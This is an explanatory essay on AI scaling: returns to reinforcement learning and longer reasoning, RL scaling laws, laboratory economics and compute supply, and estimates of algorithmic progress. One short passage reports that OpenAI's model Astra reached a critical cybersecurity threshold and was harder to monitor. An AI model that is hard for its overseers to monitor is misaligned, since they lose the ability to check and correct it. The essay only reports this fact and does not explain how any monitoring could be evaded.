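Ord found a similar RL slope in a chart from o3's launch, where a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute raised accuracy on a version of AIME from about 26% to 88%. Ord then compared RL with pretraining, where compute had grown about a hundredfold between successive GPT generations. Earlier estimates suggested that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about a thousand times as much inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, matching the improvement from one GPT generation to the next would take about a million times as much RL compute.

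The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that cutting training compute by a factor of 10 requires 10^1.4, or about 25, times as much inference compute. With this slightly better rate, Ord's method gives about 400,000 instead of a million, which is hardly more practical.

Reinforcement learning (RL) gives a poor return on compute partly because a long attempt is marked only right or wrong, while pretraining gives feedback on every token. Ord estimates that RL provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining.

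Scaling up RL added little to total training compute at first, because RL started from a small base. According to Khatri and colleagues, RL for DeepSeek's early reasoning model R1-Zero took only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining. The table shows how tenfold increases in RL compute change the total, with pretraining counted as 1.

| RL compute before | RL compute after | Increase in total training compute |
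|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.1 | 1.09 times |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.8 times |
| 1 | 10 | 5.5 times |
| 10 | 100 | 9.2 times |

A chart from xAI in July 2025 suggested that RL compute for its model Grok 4 already matched pretraining compute. Ord thought the other leading laboratories were close behind and could increase RL compute tenfold perhaps once more at low cost. After that, most progress from compute would have to come from longer reasoning.

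The millionfold figure is a rough guess because it relies on unlabeled charts from one company and scores on one mathematics exam. Ord also wrote when pretraining growth seemed to have stalled, but OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen quickly since early 2026. The argument that RL could be scaled cheaply only while it started from a small base is more secure, because once RL accounts for most of the training cost, a developer has to pay nearly the full cost of each further tenfold increase in RL compute.

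### The recurring cost of longer reasoning

A developer pays for training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (2025), Ord tried to separate the gains from training and from longer reasoning in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model. Ord assumed it was built on the previous Sonnet model and compared the two at equal answer lengths to isolate the gain from training. Ord attributed the rest of the improvement to letting the newer model write up to 30 times as much.

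| Test | Gain at equal length | Further gain from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points |
| GPQA Diamond, difficult science questions | 9 points | 15 points |
| OTIS Mock AIME, practice competition problems | 4 points | 45 points |

By this count, longer reasoning supplied 63% to 92% of the improvement. But RL trained the model to use the extra tokens well, so one could also credit RL with much of the gain in the second column. The table is better evidence that the larger part of the gain is available only to users who pay for longer answers.

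Developers may be able to turn some of this recurring cost into a one-time cost. They can let a model reason at length about many problems, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on the reasoning behind them. If the next model can solve similar problems with fewer tokens, every user benefits from reasoning that the developer paid for once. MIRI's analysis describes this as a possible form of recursive self-improvement. Ord's comparison leaves out this benefit, so it may understate the value of inference compute. But the method needs a reliable check, because otherwise the next model would learn the mistakes too.

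MIRI also found that performance levels off beyond a certain number of tokens, and that models with more training compute score higher at any inference budget. Longer reasoning is therefore only a partial substitute for training. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* predicts that, to the extent that developers rely on longer reasoning, they will be able to run fewer copies of each new model at once, and the first human-level systems will cost more.

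### A scaling law with a ceiling

Ord had to infer the returns to RL from a few published charts. Khatri and colleagues measured them in experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-back problems:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the score would approach with unlimited RL compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. With B = 2, close to the fitted value for the team's best recipe, the model has made 10% of the possible gain at one third of C_mid, 90% at three times C_mid and 99% at ten times C_mid.

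The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. The S-curve fitted to the first half predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the actual curve leveled off near 0.65. A power law of the kind used for pretraining, fitted to the same data, predicted a ceiling of 1.0. Leaving out more of the early results lowered the power law's prediction to 0.74 but didn't change the S-curve's.

The two kinds of law also hold different things fixed. Pretraining laws predict loss as the model and its training text grow. The RL law predicts the share of correct answers for one model and one set of problems. Far above C_mid, it simplifies to a power law:

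R ≈ A − D/C^B

where D is a constant. With B = 2, ten times the compute removes 99% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, ten times the compute removes only a third of the reducible loss. An RL run therefore exhausts its possible gain much sooner, and after that the developer must raise the ceiling.

Several changes raised the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison. Longer reasoning during training slowed early progress but led to a higher final score, as did processing more problems at each step. A larger mixture-of-experts model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the RL compute. Many other popular adjustments mainly changed how quickly the model approached the ceiling. Some methods that looked better in short runs had lower ceilings, so a developer who compared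 only early results could pick the wrong method.

### Fits from 2026

The best way to divide RL compute also depends on the budget. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, measured compute by the total number of attempts:

total attempts = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps

With few attempts per problem, their models improved quickly and then stalled. The best number of attempts per problem grew with the budget and then leveled off. In tests with 32 problems per step and up to 2,048 attempts at each, going beyond 512 attempts brought no further benefit. Khatri and colleagues had found almost no difference between 8 and 32 attempts per problem when the total per step was fixed, but they tested a much narrower range.

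The return on RL also depends on pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied the connection in chess, where a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on reasoning written as sequences of moves, and then used RL on puzzles. A model earned a reward only if it found every move in the solution. The results for 36 combinations of pretraining and RL fitted this law:

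R = f(L) + g(N, T) × (log₁₀ C_RL − log₁₀ C_ref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pretraining tokens, C_RL is the RL compute, and C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute. The first term, f(L), is the score when C_RL equals C_ref, and it rises as the pretraining loss falls. The second term adds g points for each tenfold increase in RL compute, and g grows mainly with the amount of pretraining data.

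More pretraining therefore raised a model's score at the same RL compute and increased the gains from further RL. This complicates Ord's comparison, which treats the gains from RL as independent of pretraining. The best split of compute shifted toward RL as the budget grew, with RL's share rising from 5% to 32% for a 20-million-parameter model. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern as the chess models, though all of these models are far smaller than the leading ones.

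Shen and colleagues used a straight line because most of their runs were too short to show a ceiling. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much this choice matters by fitting both a straight line and an S-curve to the first 200 steps of two RL runs. They then continued the runs to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two curves were often almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code leveled off as the S-curve predicted.

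A laboratory whose results have followed a straight line so far therefore cannot tell from that line how close the ceiling is. The forecasts were also less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics. Khatri and colleagues had fitted their curves to performance on the same kind of problems used in training, which is easier to forecast.

### Whether progress sped up

If RL and longer reasoning were a major advance, overall progress should have sped up when they arrived in late 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for a speedup in four measures. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data for each measure and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months.

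Three of the measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: an index of mathematics tests, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half of its attempts. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, described each measure best. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

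The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent RL training has not focused on. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could also have missed an acceleration.

The timing is good evidence that the new methods mattered, but it cannot show how much each contributed, because developers increased RL and inference compute over the same few months. The three measures that showed faster progress are also weighted heavily toward mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and RL works best. Progress may have accelerated less in other kinds of work.

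### Spending more on each task

Faster progress would be less impressive if it came mainly from higher spending. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that the cost per task can rise either because models are taking on larger tasks or because they are using more compute relative to the cost of having a person do the same task.

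Suppose a model does an hour of human work for $3, and a person would charge $100. If its successor does ten hours of human work for $30, the cost per task rises tenfold but is still 3% of what a person would charge. If the successor needs $100 to do two hours of human work, it costs half as much as a person. Developers can repeat the first kind of progress many times, but repeating the second soon makes the model more expensive than a person.

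Greenblatt suspected that progress in 2025 was mostly of the first kind, with exceptions such as the systems that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The post illustrated the argument with invented data, so it did not show whether this was true. METR's records of tasks and token use support Greenblatt's view, since successful runs have remained cheap compared with human labor as the tasks have become longer.

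Ord's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet do not contradict Greenblatt's claim, which is about later progress from one reasoning model to the next. The figures compare an ordinary model with a reasoning model on the same problems, where longer reasoning clearly raised the cost per task. Ord called comparing successive reasoning models even more important, but he lacked the data to separate the effect of RL from other improvements.

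### Still one correct answer

Game-playing programs used both reinforcement learning (RL) and extra thinking time before language models did. As Shen and colleagues recount, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from its own games in 2017, without human examples, and earlier chess programs played better by searching through possible moves. Pretrained language models can now solve some hard problems in mathematics and programming, which gives RL successes to reinforce. Developers can therefore keep improving a model after pretraining by using more compute.

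The goal has changed less. In all the language-model experiments described here, RL rewarded each attempt for being correct. Sixteen correct solutions that use the same method receive the same total reward as sixteen that use different methods, and training can narrow the range of methods a model uses. A reasoning model may consider several approaches before it replies, but the usual tests score only its final answer.

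## Why the leading laboratories made scale their strategy

More compute improves a model at every stage, but it also has to be worth its price. Anthropic's computing bill came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. The argument for spending on this scale has five premises:

1. A model's loss falls predictably as developers add parameters, data and compute.
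2. Models with a lower loss have more of the abilities that people value.
3. Laboratories can buy the inputs that much larger models need.
4. The returns from a larger model exceed its cost.
5. No other use of the same money would bring a higher return.

If all five claims are true, a laboratory should train the largest model it can afford. The evidence is strongest for the claim about loss and weakest for the two about money.

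### Sutton's argument from the history of AI

Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a general case for relying on compute in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the year before OpenAI introduced GPT-3. Sutton argued that researchers usually plan as if their compute will stay the same, so they try to improve their programs by building in human knowledge. This helps at first, but compute gets much cheaper over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, and simpler methods that can use more of it overtake the hand-built ones.

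Sutton gave four examples. In 1997 a chess program used massive search to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. This dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand chess. Twenty years later, search and learning from self-play made earlier work on human strategy in Go irrelevant. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Vision researchers once wrote programs to look for edges and simple shapes, but neural networks later did much better. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving however much compute they get.

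"The Bitter Lesson" supports the laboratories' strategy only in part. Sutton chose the examples and did not count methods that used a lot of compute and failed. His argument also depends on the falling price of compute, whereas laboratories have increased their compute mainly by spending more. Sutton wanted programs that can discover things as people do, rather than ones that contain what people have already discovered. A model pretrained on human writing contains many of those discoveries, so reinforcement learning fits his advice better than pretraining does.

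### GPT-3 as a test of scale

OpenAI tested the link between scale and ability with GPT-3. By early 2020 the largest language models had 17 billion parameters, and each increase in size had brought improvements. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, noted that loss fell smoothly with scale and correlated with performance on many tasks. They suggested that larger models might also get better at learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt, and tested this by training eight models ranging from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. The examples did not change the models' parameters, so the ability to learn from them had to come from pretraining.

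Average scores on 42 benchmarks rose with model size, and faster when the prompt included examples. On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last score matched or beat those of all models trained specifically for the test that answered without looking anything up. GPT-3 still did poorly on some tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

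The result also meant that developers could spread the cost of one large training run over many tasks, because a single model could handle those tasks from a short prompt. Previously, they had needed thousands of labeled examples to adapt a model to each task.

Average ability rises fairly steadily with scale, but results on single tasks are often erratic. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) quotes a participant at a workshop on GPT-3 who said that the growth in ability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics", which overstates its regularity. Du and colleagues pointed out that a developer who knows what loss a task requires can use a scaling law to estimate the compute needed to reach it, and so the cost. They also warned that past trends may not apply to larger models, and that companies could waste compute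 by chasing new abilities.

### Forecasting the result of a costly run

OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that had used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute. As OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) explains, the team trained the small models with the same methods and fitted this formula:

L(C) = a × C^b + c

Here b is negative and c is the irreducible loss. The team measured loss on OpenAI's source code, which it had kept out of the training data. It made the forecast shortly after the main run began, without using partial results. The forecast was highly accurate.

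A forecast like this matters because a laboratory can train hundreds of small models but can afford very few attempts at the largest one. OpenAI's report says that extensive tuning is not feasible for a run the size of GPT-4. Suppose the main run costs $1 billion. A trial with one ten-thousandth of the compute costs about $100,000, so 100 trials cost $10 million, or 1% of the main run. These trials let developers compare training recipes and estimate the final loss before they commit the rest of the money. A loss well above the forecast also suggests that something has gone wrong. Without a scaling law, the laboratory would have to spend the $1 billion to learn whether the larger model was better.

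However, the curve is shallow, so a small error in the predicted loss can be worth a lot of money. Under the 2020 compute law, 10,000 times as much compute lowers the loss by only 37%, and lowering it by 1% takes about 22% more compute. For the billion-dollar run, a 1% error in the forecast is therefore equivalent to roughly $200 million of compute.

OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's HumanEval scores were slightly less reliable. The team left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were accurate for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest one. The method does not predict what customers will pay for a model that solves more programming problems.

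Developers also cannot extend a fitted law forever. Kaplan and colleagues found that their own laws would eventually contradict each other. They recommended increasing training data only as C^0.27, where C is training compute. At that rate, their data law limits the fall in loss to about C^(−0.026), while their compute law predicts a fall of C^(−0.050). The compute law would eventually predict a lower loss than the data law allows, and the team expected its predictions to fail before that point. Where that point lies depends heavily on the exact exponents. Increasing data as fast as parameters, as the Chinchilla paper recommends, removes most of the conflict.

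### Buying the inputs

Laboratories have so far bought far more compute every year. The compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, according to Our World in Data. The highest estimate, about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, is for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. About half the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so a larger training run may be missing from the data.

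Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives growth rates for the main inputs.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of leading language models | 5 times | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5 times | Not stated |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5 times | Since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49 times | Since 2023 |

Spending has grown about 3.5-fold a year, and better chips have added a factor of about 1.49. Together these multiply to about 5.2, which roughly accounts for the yearly growth in training compute. Most of that growth comes from spending. If spending grew at the same rate for four more years, the cost of a leading training run would rise 150-fold.

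The record has recently grown more slowly than the trend. Epoch AI earlier estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most of any known model at the time. Astra used nearly twice as much 14 months later, whereas growth of five times a year would have increased the record more than sixfold.

Part of the growth in training compute came from longer runs, which laboratories cannot extend indefinitely. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, a limit that developers would reach around 2027. If run length then stopped increasing and other trends continued, growth in training compute would slow from 5-fold a year to about 3.6-fold.

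The supply of chips also limits scaling. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the top laboratories together probably used less than half. The laboratories can therefore increase their compute faster than the total supply grows for a while, by taking a larger share. That total supply grew 2.6-fold in a recent year. If it kept growing at that rate, a laboratory that started with an eighth of the supply and increased its compute fivefold a year would need all of the supply in a little over three years.

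The next few increases in scale look feasible. Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* quotes Brockman as saying that Astra was OpenAI's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips used for AI training. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* reports that Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has mentioned plans to bring 400,000 online. The largest known AI data center, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has computing power equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Besides money and chips, the limited stock of human text may also be a constraint.

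### The Scaling Paradox

Laboratories could buy all these inputs and still get poor value from them. Ord made this case in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) using the 2020 compute law, in which loss is proportional to C^(−0.05). If x is the increase in compute needed to halve the loss, then

x^(−0.05) = 1/2

x = 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰ ≈ 1,050,000

Halving the loss therefore takes about a million times as much compute. Ord defines a model's accuracy, a, as 1 divided by its loss, which turns the law into

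C = k × a²⁰

where k is a constant. For data the power is about 11, and for parameters about 13. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of the target instead of exponentially, but in practice those powers are rarely above three. Ord concluded that the laws are impressively smooth and long-lasting but describe "poor but predictable scaling".

By Ord's figures, training compute rose from 4 × 10²¹ operations for GPT-2 to 3 × 10²³ for GPT-3 and 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4, an increase of about 70 times per generation. Under the 2020 law, each such increase would raise accuracy in Ord's sense by only 24%. Better methods reduce k by a factor of about three each year, but Ord argues that they leave the power of 20 unchanged.

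The arithmetic is correct, but the answer depends on the exponent and on what one wants to halve. Kaplan and colleagues also derived a compute exponent of 0.054 from their other laws, and it fits their measurements about as well as 0.050. The corrected Chinchilla formula adds an irreducible loss of about 1.82.

| Goal | Law | Increase in compute |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the total loss | 2020 law, exponent 0.050 | About 1,050,000 times |
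| Halve the total loss | 2020 law, exponent 0.054 | About 376,000 times |
| Halve Chinchilla's total loss | Corrected Chinchilla formula | Impossible |
| Halve Chinchilla's reducible loss | Corrected Chinchilla formula | About 49 times |

Chinchilla's predicted loss is 1.97, so half of it would be far below the floor of 1.82. A floor would make the Chinchilla curve bend away from a straight line, even though the part of the loss above it still falls as a power of compute. Ord noticed this bend and took it to mean that scaling is even worse than a power law, which is true of the total loss but not of the part above the floor. Ord's definition of accuracy penalizes a model for failing to predict things that no model could predict.

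The reducible loss is the fairer measure of what a developer can improve, and halving it takes about 49 times as much compute. Returns still diminish by this measure, but far less severely than the figure of a million suggests. By these estimates, Astra used about 47 times as much compute as GPT-4. If all of that had gone into pretraining with unchanged methods, the formula implies that Astra's reducible loss would be about half of GPT-4's. The figure of 49 is uncertain, because fits to the same training runs can give very different values for the loss floor.

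### Whether the returns cover the cost

Ord's essay also suggests that poor scaling could be profitable because a model's value may grow much faster than its accuracy. Suppose value is proportional to a^m. Since C = k × a²⁰, value is then proportional to C^(m/20). Value grows faster than compute only if m is more than 20, so a 1% gain in accuracy would have to raise the model's value by more than 22%. That is a large increase, but it could happen near a threshold. For example, a program that needs constant correction may be worth little to a business, while a slightly more reliable one could do a whole job.

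If value did grow that fast, each investment would bring a larger return than the last. Ord suggests this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. He thinks Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, saw that companies could afford to increase compute thousands of times over. The possible reward was also enormous, since AI might replace more than half of human labor or begin to improve itself.

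Revenue gives some evidence about actual returns. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's revenue had grown 3.4-fold a year since reaching an annual rate of $1 billion. Anthropic's had grown tenfold a year, slowing to sevenfold after July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that compute spending has grown about threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Revenue has grown somewhat faster than compute spending, although the figures cover different periods and revenue growth reflects new customers and products as well as better models.

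Despite fast growth, Anthropic's optimistic projections in December 2025 included an operating loss of $5.2 billion for that year, before items such as interest and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI, citing The Information. OpenAI had committed about $1.4 trillion to data centers when it was reportedly earning about $13 billion a year, according to *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025). Brockman told Goldman that there was "no bend in the scaling laws". He has also said that ten times as much compute would bring OpenAI close to ten times as much revenue.

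That second claim concerns all of OpenAI's compute, much of which serves customers. If customers want more than a company can supply, the company can earn more by adding chips, even if its model stays the same. *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported in April that the industry could not meet full demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on AI that year. Unmet demand is a good reason to build data centers, but it does not show that a larger training run would pay for itself.

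Some analysts distrust the financing as well. In 2025, Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson criticized deals in which AI companies were each other's customers, suppliers and shareholders, because such deals can inflate valuations. Nvidia, for example, was taking a stake in OpenAI while OpenAI bought its chips. Luria warned of "some deflating activity" if investors decided these ties were too close, and Goldman took this to mean that investors might abandon companies such as Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave. Laboratories that still lose money also need confident investors to fund their next training run.

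The calculation also leaves out risks to other people, so a training run can be profitable for a laboratory and still leave everyone else worse off. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's "critical" cybersecurity threshold, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) also reports that OpenAI delayed the release for more safety testing and acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor.

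### The slowdown of late 2024

In November 2024, several news reports suggested that making models larger was no longer producing the expected gains. Platformer's *AI companies hit a scaling wall* collected them. According to The Information, OpenAI staff found that Orion, the company's next large model, improved on its predecessor far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3, and might be no better at coding. Bloomberg reported that a new version of Google's Gemini had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus.

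Sutskever, who had left OpenAI that year to found Safe Superintelligence, told Reuters that the gains from scaling pretraining had leveled off. He called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said that researchers were now looking for the next thing. But he said that scaling the right thing mattered more than ever.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied online, "There is no wall." Amodei, who co-wrote the 2020 paper, admitted that only past experience gave reason to expect further progress, but thought scaling would probably continue. Both had a financial interest in that view, and Anthropic was reportedly raising billions of dollars at the time.

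One proposed explanation was that laboratories had used up the best text and that synthetic text had not yet made up for the shortage. In Interconnects' *Scaling realities*, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued that scaling still worked technically but that ordinary users noticed less improvement. GPT-4 could already handle most everyday chat, so it was unclear what a better chat model would look like. People inside the laboratories had told Lambert that the scaling curves were starting to bend slightly and that higher spending was straightening them again.

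OpenAI released Orion in early 2025 as GPT-4.5. The company's later figures support Lambert's distinction, since GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than GPT-4o, but o1 gained more ability from reinforcement learning with almost no change in loss. Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made* reports that Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former head of research, expected 2025 to be about reasoning while pretraining brought diminishing returns. The slowdown in pretraining was temporary. The loss of OpenAI's models began to fall quickly in early 2026, and that September the company released Astra from its largest training run yet.

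### Other uses for the same chips

Chips used for a large pretraining run can't serve customers or run experiments at the same time. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that a run of 10²⁷ operations would need at least 200,000 GPUs, at a time when OpenAI had about 500,000. OpenAI would probably have had to set aside around half its chips for three months, which Josh You said would be "pretty irresponsible". By one estimate, serving users already took 44% of the company's compute.

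OpenAI at first chose a smaller training run for GPT-5, which Epoch AI estimates used less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI attributes this to better returns from post-training. Scaling up post-training further would have taken more time, and OpenAI was under strong pressure to release a model. Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI would return to larger runs once it knew how to use more compute in post-training. OpenAI did return to a larger run with Astra, whose total training compute is estimated at 6% below 10²⁷ FLOP.

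Brockman defended large pretraining runs in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, an April 2026 interview with Kantrowitz. He said the gains from each stage of development multiply, and that better pretraining makes the later stages easier because the model starts more capable and learns faster from its mistakes. Chess experiments by Shen and colleagues support this, since models with more pretraining gained more from the same increase in reinforcement learning.

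But Brockman also said that OpenAI does not always make a model as large as it could. The company must run the model many times during reinforcement learning and then for users, so it weighs intelligence against the cost of use. Given these costs, the argument for scale implies that a laboratory should spend each extra dollar on whichever stage brings the most benefit, which will sometimes mean training a smaller model and doing more post-training.

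The same scarcity limits how many kinds of AI a laboratory can pursue. OpenAI closed its Sora video product partly because it used a different technology from the GPT models. Brockman said the company lacked enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems. When asked whether OpenAI might miss something by concentrating on text models, he answered "absolutely, yes" but said the field requires choices.

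Laboratories can also spend the money on research into better methods. OpenAI's projected spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included, even though its final training run was smaller. Ord sees the inefficiency of current scaling as a sign that much better methods may exist, since people become intelligent without reading the whole internet. If researchers found such a method, laboratories could apply it immediately in the data centers they had already built.

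## How much progress came from compute and how much from better methods

Methods improve every year, so a laboratory can get a better model from the chips it already has. Researchers call this algorithmic progress and measure it by the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given loss or level of ability. Most estimates also include gains from better training text. The estimates show that methods have improved quickly, but they differ on the rate. Some of the gains appear only when a laboratory also uses more compute.

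### Effective compute

Suppose a developer needs 3 × 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain loss, and a new method reaches the same loss with 10²⁴. The efficiency gain is 3. If the developer uses the new method but still spends 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the model will be as good as one that took 9 × 10²⁴ operations with the old method. That larger number is the effective compute:

effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

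Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, tripling effective compute cuts the reducible loss by 18%.

If methods became three times as efficient each year while training compute kept growing fivefold, effective compute would grow 15-fold a year. Ability tends to rise with the logarithm of compute, so each factor's share of the improvement is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total growth. Methods would account for log 3 / log 15, or 41%, of the yearly improvement. The table shows this share for other growth rates.

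| Yearly efficiency gain | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share due to methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 7.5 times | 20% |
| 3 times | 15 times | 41% |
| 6 times | 30 times | 53% |
| 10 times | 50 times | 59% |
| 50 times | 250 times | 71% |

Published estimates cover this whole range, so the answer to whether compute or methods did more depends on which estimate one trusts.

### Estimates from released models

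Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate the gain from better methods using data on released models. One is to choose a level of ability and track how much compute models needed to reach it in successive years. Few models are at any one level, so the estimates are noisy, and some are as high as 30,000-fold a year. The other is to fit a formula that relates ability to compute and release date across all the models. This uses more data but relies on the formula being right. One common version assumes that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times too high.

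*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) applied a formula of this kind to more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. The compute needed to reach a given score halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The eight-month figure is equivalent to a 2.8-fold reduction each year, and the common figure of threefold a year comes from it. Growth in compute still contributed more to progress over the period than better methods did.

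A later estimate used ability instead of loss. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln C + b

where C is training compute. The slope k shows how much ability extra compute adds when the method stays the same, and b shows how good the method is. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

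Measuring k is hard because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. The team therefore measured it within three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes that shared a training recipe. The average value of k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly efficiency gain was e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

That figure depends heavily on a few models. The slope from Llama 2 alone gives a fourfold gain, while the shallower slope from Llama 3.1 gives a 20-fold gain. A shallower slope means that compute adds less ability, so more of the improvement must have come from better methods. The full range runs from no gain to 50-fold.

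On the same scale, the best models improved by about 0.55 points a year. The rise of 0.297 in b is slightly more than half of this, in line with the table. Ivanov's estimate for open-weight models was also about half, but it measured the gain in ability at a fixed loss. Better methods can also lower the loss, so the two figures measure different things.

Neither estimate by Ho and colleagues fully captures improvements in post-training. Epoch AI's newsletter includes post-training in its best guess of 10-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

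### Gains that grow with scale

If efficiency had grown tenfold each year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. That is hard to reconcile with the two models' broadly similar designs.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used experiments to look for the source of the gains. The 2024 estimate implies that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team replaced newer components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, improved efficiency only 7.9 times. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7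 times, so the improvements partly overlap. Even including published estimates for changes the team did not test, the total gain for small models stayed below 100 times.

The team then trained both designs at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer can refer back to any earlier token directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The transformer's loss fell faster as compute increased, so its advantage grew with scale.

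A short calculation shows how fast such an advantage grows. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−p) with the old method and as C^(−q) with the new one, where q is larger than p. To match a new-method run with compute C, the old method needs compute proportional to C^(q/p). The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two:

gain ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

If q equals p, the gain is the same at every scale. If q is 20% larger than p, the gain rises by 58% with each tenfold increase in compute.

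Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023.

| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of the total, by logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a transformer with the 2020 split of compute | 352 times | 72% |
| From the 2020 split to the Chinchilla split | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other changes | 2.6 times | 12% |
| Total | About 3,360 times | 100% |

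The gain from the Chinchilla split also grows with scale, because under the 2020 advice larger models fell further short of the training text they needed. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a LessWrong post, suggests this is one reason the advice wasn't corrected until 2022.

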